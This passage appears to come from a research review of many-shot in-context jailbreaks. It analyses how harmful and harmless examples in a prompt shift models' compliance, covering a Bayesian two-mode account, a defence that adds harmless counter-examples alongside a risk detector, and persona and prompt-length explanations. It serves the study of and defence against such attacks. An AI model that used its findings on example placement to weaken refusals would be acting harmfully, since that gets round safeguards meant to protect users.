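Discounting can explain why harmful examples had about the same effect at the start of the prompt as in the middle. In both cases, at least 16 harmless examples came between the harmful ones and the request. At a discount rate of 0.47, an example 16 places back keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight, so moving it to 32 places back makes almost no difference.

The same discount can't easily explain dilution. In those experiments, at least eight harmful examples followed the harmless ones, so at a rate of 0.47 the harmless examples should have kept at most about 0.2% of their weight. Yet they roughly halved the odds of compliance in Llama. Slower forgetting could let the early harmless examples still have an effect, but it would also make harmful examples in the middle count for noticeably more than those at the start. The rate for coin flips may not apply to conversations,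 but no single rate seems likely to fit both results.

### Two modes and a defence based on them

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, propose a Bayesian account for models that take images as well as text. In their account, a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and each example shifts the odds between them:

log-odds of the harmful mode = log[λ/(1 − λ)] + k[rα − (1 − r)β]

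λ is the prior probability of the harmful mode, k is the number of examples and r is the harmful share. α is the average evidence from a harmful example for the harmful mode, and β is the average evidence from a harmless example for the safe mode.

The formula assumes that β is positive, so it predicts that harmless examples dilute the effect of harmful ones. Dai and Patel's results show that this isn't true of every model, since β would be about zero in the finished OLMo and negative in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. But measurements by Zhang and colleagues support the assumption for the seven models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every model gave harmful replies less often with four harmful and four harmless examples than with the four harmful examples alone. This was true for all three types of prompt, with an average difference of 5.5 points.

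The researchers looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B by recording its activations under different sets of examples. They reduced the activations to fewer dimensions and fitted mixtures of one to four bell-shaped clusters. They then compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Clusters | Score |
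|---|---|
| 1 | 100,988 |
| 2 | 96,813 |
| 3 | 100,323 |
| 4 | 104,936 |

Two clusters fitted the activations best, but this is weak evidence for the two modes the theory requires. The activations could form two groups because the researchers gave the model two kinds of example, or because its replies were mostly either refusals or harmful answers. A model that copied its examples would probably produce two clusters as well. The test also covered only one model, and finding two clusters doesn't show that the model weighs them by Bayes' rule.

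The account suggests that adding harmless examples just before the user's request, as counter-evidence, could defend against attacks. With five added to every prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful replies to one set of image-based attacks 38.1% of the time, down from 57.7%. But harmless examples also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With eight in every prompt, the average benchmark score fell from 72.1 to 70.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 79.1 to 76.8 for a larger model in the same family.

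Zhang and colleagues reduced this drawback with a detector that estimates how risky each prompt is. The system leaves low-risk prompts alone, adds harmless examples to medium-risk ones and refuses the riskiest. Harmful replies fell to 25.6%, and the benchmark score was 71.5. Part of the improvement came from the refusals, which alone lowered the rate to 46.8%, while adding harmless examples alone lowered it to 34.9%.

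The harmless counter-examples may also work partly because they come last, since Dai and Patel's models strongly favoured the latest examples. Zhang and colleagues say that the timing of evidence doesn't matter because they saw similar trends when they spread the examples over several turns of a conversation, but this didn't change which examples came last. They would need to put the same harmless examples at the start of the prompt to measure the effect of position.

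### Whether the model infers a harmless persona

Dai and Patel suggest that in Llama and Gemma, harmless examples reinforce the persona of a "helpful and harmless" assistant. This is consistent with dilution, but the persona account could explain no effect or amplification just as easily. Suppose the examples are evidence for either the ordinary assistant or a persona that answers everything. If both would always answer a harmless request, a harmless example should make no difference, as in OLMo. If the ordinary assistant refuses one harmless request in ten, each answered request is about 1.1 times as likely under the persona that answers everything, which gives amplification. If the alternative is instead a malicious persona that is 98% as likely as the assistant to give each polite answer, 31 independent examples would multiply the odds of that persona by 0.53, close to the effect in Llama.

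Copying could also explain dilution. Attention is limited, so harmless examples could draw some of it away from the harmful ones. The model would then move back towards its behaviour with no examples, but not past it.

Llama complied with fewer harmful requests when the prompt mixed harmless and harmful examples. It complied with 33.8% of them with no examples, about 23% with 48 harmless examples followed by 16 harmful ones, and 15.8% with the same number of each in random order. No example contained a refusal, so Llama can't have copied its extra refusals from the prompt.

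This is the best evidence for an inferred persona in these experiments, but it is also hard for the persona account to explain. A harmful answer should be very unlikely from a harmless assistant, so 16 of them ought to outweigh 48 ordinary answers that almost any persona would give. If the evidence simply added up, three harmless answers would have to outweigh one harmful answer to produce this result. The contrast between the two kinds of request might instead have made Llama treat the harmful ones as more suspect, which would be inference about the user more than about the assistant.

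Prompt length is another possible cause. Each example could be up to 2,000 characters long, or roughly 500 tokens, so 64 of them could add about 32,000 tokens. In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, random padding raised refusal in one model and lowered it in another, and the rise began after only about 10,000 tokens. Such differences between models could produce both dilution and amplification. Dai and Patel did not compare their examples with neutral text of the same length, and they do not identify the internal mechanism.

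Such a comparison would show whether the content of the harmless examples matters. The steering method in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* could then test more directly for a persona. Researchers could derive a vector for a harmless assistant from unrelated text and check whether harmless examples move Llama's activations along it. If the examples strengthen a persona, they should also change behaviour unrelated to refusal, such as making Llama less likely to recommend a reckless investment.
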